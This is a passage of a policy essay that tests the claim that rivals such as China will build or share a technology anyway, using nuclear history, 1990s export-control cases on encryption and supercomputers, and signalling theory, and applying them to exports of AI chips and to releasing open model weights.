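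Stimson proposed that the United States stop improving and making bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the others' consent. The three might share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson that month, noted in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the plan did not include revealing how to make atomic weapons.

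Stimson's reasoning differs from "China will do it anyway". He admitted that his approach might get the Soviets into production "a little sooner", but he thought this a smaller risk than an embittered rival with the bomb. In terms of the earlier formula, he accepted a shorter delay (d) in the hope of reducing the resulting harm (H). His argument would therefore hold whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty, whereas a seller who says that refusing is pointless has to be right about the delay.

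Stimson also argued both that the Soviet Union could soon build the bomb itself and that an American offer to share it would be valuable to the Soviets. These arguments are usually hard to reconcile, because an offer to share is worth little to a rival that can soon make the same thing. But Stimson was mainly offering American restraint, which only the United States could provide.

The weak point of Stimson's proposal was its reliance on trust. He told Truman that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him, and he didn't mention inspection. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, was more careful. According to the summary in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Acheson also considered secrecy futile, but he wanted the two sides to exchange scientific information gradually and to give up further weapons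 work under adequate inspection. He advised that the first approach to Moscow should reveal little beyond what was already public.

### The cabinet debate

Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September. The minutes, in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), give most speakers only a line or two. Stimson said America had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Acheson, Patterson and four others agreed with him. Commerce secretary Henry Wallace added that nobody could restrain science.

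Treasury secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. He asked whether America would give everything and receive nothing, and said that if it gave away the bomb, then to be consistent it should give away every other military device too. He also recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then ignored the danger until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to "carry a big stick". Three others preferred to wait. One of them, John Snyder, thought America could use the issue to find out how far other countries would cooperate.

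Vinson attacked a plan to give away the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. Truman had to point out that they were discussing an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge. Debates about AI exports get confused in the same way when one person is talking about chatbots and another about model weights.

In the end, Truman preferred a plan from Vannevar Bush, who had directed America's wartime research. Bush wanted negotiations at the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against, according to the official history on OSTI, a US Energy Department website. Secretary of State James Byrnes liked the idea because it put off dealing directly with the Soviets. This led to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which Moscow rejected, so nobody tested Stimson's direct approach.

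Stimson's proposal might have failed anyway. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. Stalin might have accepted the scientific exchange and continued the programme in secret.

### How long it took

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects American forecasts of when the Soviets would catch up on the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different answers in three months. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had worked on the bomb, expected the Soviets to catch up much sooner, as did Leo Szilard.

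| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts advising Stimson | By September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949–1965 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–1965 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–1965 |
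| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–1953 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–1953 |

The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, 13 days short of four years after Stimson's memorandum. Only the range given to Stimson includes that date, and it was so wide that it was almost certain to be right. CIA historians record that American intelligence had barely changed its estimate in the nearly three years before the test proved it wrong.

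Groves had consulted American industrialists. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that a DuPont official told Groves Soviet mechanics were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive thought a uranium enrichment plant would take them at least ten years without American knowledge. As late as 1948, Groves wrote that even the complete blueprints would not have given the Soviets a bomb within a decade. Houghton calls his mistake mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had.

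Groves was right about the obstacles. According to Gordin, the uranium shortage and the ruined economy slowed the Soviets most. Groves had contributed to the shortage by secretly gaining control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But he had underestimated Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first and could seize factories from Eastern Europe. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

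This history suggests that controlling a scarce material can delay a rival even when the science is bound to spread. The machines that make advanced chips may be easier to control than uranium, which a rival could find by prospecting. But American officials could be repeating Groves's mistake. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The production estimates for Huawei support him for now, but officials in 1945 also had good evidence of Soviet industrial weakness.

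### What the spies contributed

The 1949 test is an imperfect guide to what the Soviets could have done alone, because their agents inside the Manhattan Project supplied a great deal of technical detail. Gordin notes that none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for this, and that even Groves, who knew the most about the spying, seems not to have taken it into account.

A review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb describes how a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. By then, Soviet intelligence had a copy of the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

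Having information about the Manhattan Project was not enough for the Soviet bomb project. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he had to suggest promising ideas in seminars and let them do the research themselves (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995, drawing on Holloway). Stalin and his circle knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even as the Americans prepared their first test.

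Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, estimates that the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall saved the Soviets one or two years in building an atomic bomb. If that rough figure is right, the Soviets would have needed five or six years without the spies, which is what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz predicted. Captured German specialists also sped up the work, especially on uranium enrichment, but the Soviets could have succeeded without them.

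The claim that the Soviets would get the bomb anyway was true, and probably would have been even without spies. That supported Stimson's case for negotiating early, while America still had something to offer, but it would not have justified giving Stalin the blueprints in 1945, which might have brought his first test forward by a year or more.

### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an international agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States began to share nuclear technology widely, offering other countries research reactors, fuel and training if they promised not to use them for weapons. Part of the motive was competition with the Soviet Union, which was offering nuclear help too. American officials worried that neutral countries would turn to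 Moscow, a concern much like today's argument about the Gulf.

In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with the reactor that later produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The suppliers were right that India could get a reactor elsewhere, but their competition, which Gheorghe describes, also helped India avoid inspections. If they had all insisted on inspections in the 1950s, India would have found it much harder to get an uninspected reactor.

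The damage also came 18 years after the sale, so a calculation covering three or even ten years would have missed it. Abe Fortas, a senior Interior Department official, had told the 1945 cabinet meeting that the bomb could not be kept secret for long once countries used atomic energy in industry. He was arguing for developing industrial uses, but his remark also describes the risk of exporting them.

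Atoms for Peace contributed to India's bomb, but most countries that received reactors never built a weapon, and Eisenhower's proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. For an AI data centre in a third state, the main lesson of the Indian case is that a seller should not accept a buyer's promise about how it will be used without a way to check.

### Why Gorbachev did not believe Reagan

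Ronald Reagan offered to share defences against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union before they existed. He had started the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to develop these defences, some of which would be based in space. The Soviets feared that a country with working defences could attack first and survive the weakened retaliation.

When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, they nearly agreed to deep cuts in nuclear weapons. To calm Soviet fears, Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence system once it worked. Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't share even oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He wanted work on the system confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

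Reagan may well have been sincere, but he would leave office in January 1989, long before there was a missile defense system to share, and he couldn't guarantee that a later president, Congress or the Pentagon would keep his word. A complete set of plans would also have shown the Soviets how to defeat the American system. His offer wasn't credible because a promise, like a threat, is believable only if the person making it could carry it out and would still want to when the time came.

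Aschenbrenner's plan to share the benefits of AI with China after America has won would meet the same objection. Beijing would have to believe that a country with a decisive advantage would keep a promise it no longer needed to keep. The bargain that Stafford and Trager model avoids this by having the leader share one discovery at a time, so each side can stop if the other cheats. Gorbachev's complaint about dairy machinery suggests that relaxing controls on something less sensitive would be a practical first step. Washington did the opposite in November 2026, when it tightened chip controls days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

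### Sharing locks instead of weapons

Rivals have found it easier to share ways of preventing accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without the right code. American officials described the principle openly so that the Soviets would learn of it, but they did not share working locks or detailed designs. It is hard to know how much this changed Soviet practice, because Moscow had its own reasons for controlling its weapons tightly.

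In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might cause a nuclear explosion, which required no transfer of technology. The most practical help came after the Soviet Union broke up, when the United States paid for secure storage, safer transport containers and better protection of nuclear material in Russia. These measures made warheads harder to steal without revealing how to build them.

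The detailed design of a lock is more sensitive, because it may reveal how the weapon works or how to get past the lock. The recipient may also distrust the technology. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but reportedly held back its own lock technology, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American devices would contain a hidden kill switch. Chinese regulators similarly worried about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip.

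### The US–China dialogue on AI

For AI, the closest equivalent would be sharing methods for testing and controlling models while withholding the models and chips. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) proposed that Washington and Beijing begin by exchanging information about AI risks and how to assess and reduce them, without expecting an agreement at first. Later, independent auditors could test every model for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Websites that distribute Chinese open models to Americans would have to check that those models had passed.

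This plan gives China a reason to take part that is unrelated to acquiring American technology. MacCarthy expects each country to ban the other's models if it can't be sure they are safe, so both would lose customers. But even test results can be sensitive. A careful report on how well a model breaks into computer networks might help defenders prepare, but it could also show a foreign army which model to copy.

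Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Bessent discussed AI with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

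Days later, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording". The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

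Bessent has suggested that the talks cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be closer to sharing a safety method than anything else announced so far.

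The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced less than that. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

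By late November the announced results were plans for talks and a warning channel, and a spoken understanding about military AI. Neither government had announced that it would give the other a model, chips or research methods as part of the dialogue. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, and Bessent calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

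The warning channel still needs much work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

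Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. America leads, he said, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a state that is close behind may likewise turn down a deal because it would rather try to win. Both sides can accept a warning channel without giving up hope of winning, which probably helps explain why they were able to agree on one.

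## How to test the claim that a rival will do it anyway

American export law gives exporters a formal way to make this claim, through a test called foreign availability. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denies a company's licence application, the company can try to show that the buyer could get much the same thing abroad. If it succeeds, the government has to approve the sale unless it has foreign policy reasons to refuse or the president intervenes.

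### The legal test

The procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It applies only to items that the United States controls for national security reasons. The foreign item has to meet four conditions:

1. It is available in fact, which means that the country can make it or get it from another country.
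2. It comes from a source outside the United States. Useful evidence includes the names of foreign manufacturers and a list showing where the parts come from.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For China, Russia and the other countries that the rule treats as most sensitive, this means enough to meet their military needs, so that American exports would add little to their military strength.
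4. It is of comparable quality. It must be alike in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life, and in anything else relevant to why the United States controls the item.

The last condition is stricter than a comparison of benchmark scores because it depends on the reason for the control. If Washington controls a chip because the chip can train frontier models, a Chinese chip that is good only at running finished models isn't comparable.

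The test is about what a country can get now, so none of the conditions involves delay. A company can use evidence of spare factory capacity, but a forecast that Huawei will have plenty of chips in 2029 would not be enough.

BIS accepts catalogues, sales receipts, shipping documents, photographs, eyewitness reports and samples as evidence, but warns that one piece is rarely enough. It also gathers its own evidence from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. A company whose claim succeeds gets permission only for the items, countries and quantities in its application. The commerce secretary must refuse a sale that would itself make the control ineffective, so a company can't use a small foreign supply to justify a large American one.

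If the president overrides a finding of foreign availability, the government must spend six months trying to persuade the foreign supplier's government to cut off the supply. The president can extend that period by up to a year. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the licence requirement. So the law allows for the possibility that a rival's supply can be stopped, but gives the government limited time to stop it.

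The rule is outdated. Its list of sensitive countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. It also has a large gap, because a president can loosen controls without applying the test. The rule protects exporters from unnecessary controls, but it does not stop officials from lifting a control by citing a foreign alternative that nobody has checked.

### Encryption in the 1990s

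Software companies in the 1990s said that export controls on encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, were pointless because foreigners could buy it elsewhere. They had good evidence, but they couldn't use the legal test for foreign availability because President Clinton (1996) exempted encryption from it in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*. He said that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that arguing about those products in public or in court could reveal classified information.

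*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In December 1997 the count had been 656, from 29 countries. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the export controls, paid for part of the survey, but a sceptic could check the results because the survey listed the products and their makers.

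A count of products can still exaggerate how good the alternatives are. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised. Customers often couldn't tell, so American companies could lose sales to worse products. But for the NSA, which wanted to read foreign messages, these weaker products were not equivalent to American ones.

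There was also evidence that the controls had helped create competitors. Brokat, a German company, got into Internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A committee that advised the Commerce Department said in 1998 that Brokat had half the European market.

The government largely gave way. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it announced simpler rules in September 1999 and published them in January 2000. It still reviewed products before sale and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Encryption products remained available from other countries. The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016) reports that researchers found at least 865 encryption products in 55 countries,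 546 of them from outside the United States.

The companies' claim was therefore mostly true, partly because most new encryption products were software. Anyone with one copy can make more, so a foreign supplier never runs out. The same is true of open weights but not of chips.

### Supercomputers in the 1990s

In January 1996, the Clinton administration loosened export controls on powerful computers, which officials rated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the new rules, civilian buyers in China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The decision rested mainly on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study said that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997.

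The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, examined the decision in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). It found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. For example, the study said computers become hard to track once a certain number have been sold, but put that number anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also said the cost of control was no longer tolerable, without estimating that cost. It did not examine how China or Russia might use the computers for military purposes, although that was part of its assignment.

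GAO then looked for the foreign suppliers. American companies dominated sales abroad and competed mainly with one another. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two said they had sold nothing to the group of countries that included China and Russia, and the third gave figures only by region. A German company had sold a few machines to those countries. Japan and Germany had their own export controls. China had used American technology to build computers of about 2,500 MTOPS, but only in small numbers.

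The most telling evidence came from the American manufacturers, who had every reason to name any sales they had lost to foreign companies. GAO's companion report, *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), records that they could not name a single such sale in those countries.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea that made little sense in a global market. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress six months earlier that the key to effective controls was "setting control levels above foreign availability." The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that American exports help create foreign availability, as when China used American technology in its own machines.

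The Stanford researchers had a point about the trend. GAO rated a good personal computer chip of 1998 at 408 MTOPS, so 2,000 MTOPS was about five times as much. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, a common rule of thumb, an ordinary PC would reach that level in about three and a half years. But the claim was premature. Before then, American companies exported 77 of these computers to China, between January 1996 and September 1997. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that such machines could help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other country's, but the government had commissioned that study only after loosening the controls.

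The administration raised the limits again in July 1999. GAO said it could not assess the reasons this time, because officials had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

William Reinsch, the trade specialist who compares today's Gulf chip deals with the encryption dispute, was then the official in charge of export controls. *Senate Hearing 105-871* shows that he testified for Commerce when senators took up GAO's findings. In his recent article for CSIS, he complains that people who want tighter controls argue from what "could" happen, and often win because nobody can prove that the risk is zero. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to the argument that "China could supply it."

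### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements carry less information the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's. If a salesman would say that China is about to catch up whether or not it was true, a customer learns almost nothing from hearing him say it.

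Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China will supply a buyer if America refuses. An American chipmaker then tells her that China will. She believes the chipmaker would say this 98 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate should rise from 40 to 42 per cent.

Suppose instead she learns that a Chinese company has built a factory to serve export customers. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing this if China means to supply the buyer, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her estimate should rise to 80 per cent. A factory is a costly signal, because a company that was bluffing would be much less likely to pay for one.

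An interested party's silence can also be informative. If the official asked the chipmaker directly and it could not say that China would supply the buyer, the official should lower the estimate from 40 to about 12 per cent. This is why the computer manufacturers' failure to name a lost sale mattered so much.

The political scientist James Fearon argued that a government can make its intentions believable in two ways: by spending money in advance, or by committing itself so publicly that backing down would hurt it. For AI, the first might be a chip factory or a signed contract to deliver servers, and the second a public promise to release a model by a certain date. A statement in a five-year plan that China will lead the world in AI is closer to mere talk, at least until money follows.

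When a government makes a sacrifice for a goal, that is evidence that it wants the goal, but not that it can achieve it. Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips out of the country while its own laboratories were short of them. This is good evidence that Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips, but it isn't evidence that Huawei can make enough to replace them.

People who argue against sharing AI with China have interests too. Anthropic gains if Washington keeps chips from its Chinese competitors, so its claims that China is far behind need checking. Claims from either side can be tested the way intelligence officials tested Altman's in 2017, when he said China had a project to build AGI and they looked for evidence themselves.

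### The missile gap, and a build-up that Washington missed

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

In August 1960, American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by the middle of 1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. All of them had much the same evidence, but the Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. New spy satellites then began to photograph the Soviet Union, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.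 The true number seems to have been about four. The Army and Navy had come closest, although they had an interest in a low number.

Khrushchev and the U.S. Air Force both gained if Americans believed in the missile gap, for opposite reasons. An American who heard the same claim from both might have taken it as independent confirmation. Chinese AI founders who want investors and American AI companies that want fewer rules can reinforce each other's claims in the same way.

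A few years later, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet missile buildup. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1965 that the Soviets had given up trying to match the American missile force. By about 1970, they had more long-range missiles than the United States, which had 1,054. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets had built and found most of them too low. American estimates had also put the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came.

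The satellites that disproved the missile gap did not prevent this second error, because they could show a silo once workers had started digging but not a decision to dig several hundred more. Costly signals are therefore better evidence of what a rival will have in one or two years than in ten. Someone who says in 2026 that China has too few chip factories to equip the Gulf may be right until 2028 and wrong after that.

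### Six reasons people give for thinking China is ahead

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, described in ChinaTalk what she calls the "but China" bundle, six beliefs that people in Washington cite as evidence that China is catching up or winning, even though tests keep finding its models months behind. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and the others concern outcomes (commercial success, the use of Chinese open models, and the spread of AI through the economy).

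People who claim that researchers are leaving America point to well-known ones who have moved back to China. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones offer. These figures are evidence against the claim, but they are less informative about people who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek is said to have drawn on many of those.

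China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian says cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips but can't make up for its lack of advanced ones.

According to Qian, Chinese and American laboratories start with much the same, mostly Western, text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and Chinese companies rarely share data with one another. This weakens the argument that China's surveillance and closed Internet give its laboratories more to train on. Progress also depends increasingly on a later stage of training that needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing such data is young. Qian cites an estimate that this stage took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026.

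Qian sees the same errors behind many of these beliefs. People mistake an ambition in a government document for an achievement, a resource for a capability, or one impressive company for a whole country. Each error makes the substitution claim look stronger than it is. But she also argues that a lack of advanced chips is the main thing holding China back, so her argument doesn't support selling them to China.

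One writer on whether America can afford to slow AI development complains mainly that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and in practice they wanted the lead to be as large as possible. If no lead is enough, China will always be a reason not to regulate.

Suppose a government wants to be three months ahead when a slowdown ends, and its estimate of the lead could be wrong by two months. It would then need a measured lead of 11 months for a six-month slowdown. The present lead of about seven months would allow a slowdown of two months. People will disagree about each of these numbers, but they could check them.

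Likewise, an official who says that an export sale won't endanger the American lead should say how many months of that lead she is prepared to lose.

### Eight questions

The legal test and the cases above suggest eight questions to ask anyone who says that a rival will do it anyway.

1. What exactly will the rival do? Building a model, selling it abroad and publishing its weights are different things.
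2. By when? "Soon" can't be wrong, so ask for a date.
3. How good will it be at the thing that worries us?
4. How much of it will there be, and will any be left over for the buyer in question?
5. What is the evidence? Deliveries are better evidence than a catalogue, and a catalogue is better than a speech.
6. Who gains if we believe it, and does anyone who would rather it were false agree?
7. What has the rival already paid for, or given up, to do it?
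8. If the claim turns out to be false, can we take back what we supplied?

A claim doesn't need good answers to all eight questions. If a supplier can cut off access at any time, weak evidence may be enough, because a mistake is easy to correct. If it can't, the answers to the other questions need to be much better.

### An example: publishing model weights

Suppose an American lab is thinking of publishing the weights of its best model. Someone there says, "Chinese labs will publish an equally capable open-weight model soon, so publishing ours adds nothing."

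"Equal" needs a definition first. Epoch AI puts the lag for open models at four to six months in general ability, while the AI Security Institute puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the laboratory published on 1 January 2027, these figures would suggest a Chinese equivalent between May and August.

For a particular model, the answer can be much less clear. The American Conservative suggested that a Chinese model released in June 2026 might already match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gives later dates for a Chinese model that matches Mythos. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu promised one before the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. Washington was already struggling to respond to Mythos in April, so these dates imply a lag of at least eight to ten months. The forecasters may have used different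 standards, so a laboratory worried about cyberattacks should test how well the Chinese model can carry them out.

Both of those forecasts have dates, so anyone will be able to check them. The co-founder made his to Elon Musk on X, where boasting carries little risk, although missing his own deadline would be embarrassing. More importantly, both forecasts are about whether a model will exist, not whether a Chinese company will publish the model's weights.

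Past releases are better evidence that a rival would do it anyway. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot release capable open models every few months. Each time, the company gives away something expensive and can't take it back. China's government also gains, because Chinese models can spread abroad without an export licence. Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it came out and had some government funding, turned out to be based on DeepSeek's V3. Singapore's main national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. If Beijing stopped open releases, it would lose some of this influence.

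But Beijing considered those releases safe, and it may not think the same of the next ones. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported the same month that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent.

A few days later, President Xi said in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one contributor at first took this as strong support for openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance them in this case.

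Beijing could act quickly if it decided to. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote their rules for generative AI. Companies still have to submit test results, mostly about political content, and Beijing could add tests for cyberattacks. A standards body is also drafting rules for how companies release open models.

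The earlier formula shows how much the added harm depends on Beijing's decision. The table assumes that the Chinese model would be just as capable and that either model would cause harm at a constant rate for two years. The probabilities are guesses, chosen to show the range.

| What Beijing does | Chance of an equal Chinese open release | Delay | Harm that publishing adds, out of 24 months' worth |
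|---|---|---|---|
| Lets releases continue | 95% | 4 months | 5 months (21%) |
| Restricts some releases | 60% | 6 months | 13.2 months (55%) |
| Restricts most of the strongest models | 30% | 7 months | 18.9 months (79%) |

Publishing adds harm in all of these cases, even the first, where it adds five months' worth before anybody would have built defences against an open model of that strength. The number of published copies makes no difference, because one is enough for everyone who has the chips to run it.

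The delay may also shorten if the American laboratory publishes its model's weights. Chinese developers could study the weights and build on them, which is easier than training on another model's answers, so their next model might arrive sooner. And if Beijing is still deciding whether a model this capable is too dangerous to release, an American release would remove much of the reason to hold back.

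The people making the claim may also have something to gain. A company that publishes its weights can attract users and researchers, while one that sells access to a closed model benefits if governments think open weights are dangerous, so neither is a good judge of what Beijing will do.

Since the laboratory can't recall the weights once it publishes them, its best choice is usually to wait. If a Chinese company publishes an equal model in June, the American laboratory can publish in July and add very little harm. It loses some users and influence while it waits, particularly in countries that are now choosing which open model to build on. But those losses are smaller and easier to reverse than the harm from releasing a dangerous model that nobody else was going to publish.

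The claim is much stronger for a less capable model. If an American laboratory wants to publish a model no more capable than the Chinese ones anyone can already download, the rival already has an equivalent and the delay is zero. Publishing it adds almost no danger and gives developers in Japan or Singapore an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. The laboratory doesn't need a forecast to justify publishing, because it can download the Chinese models and compare them with its own.
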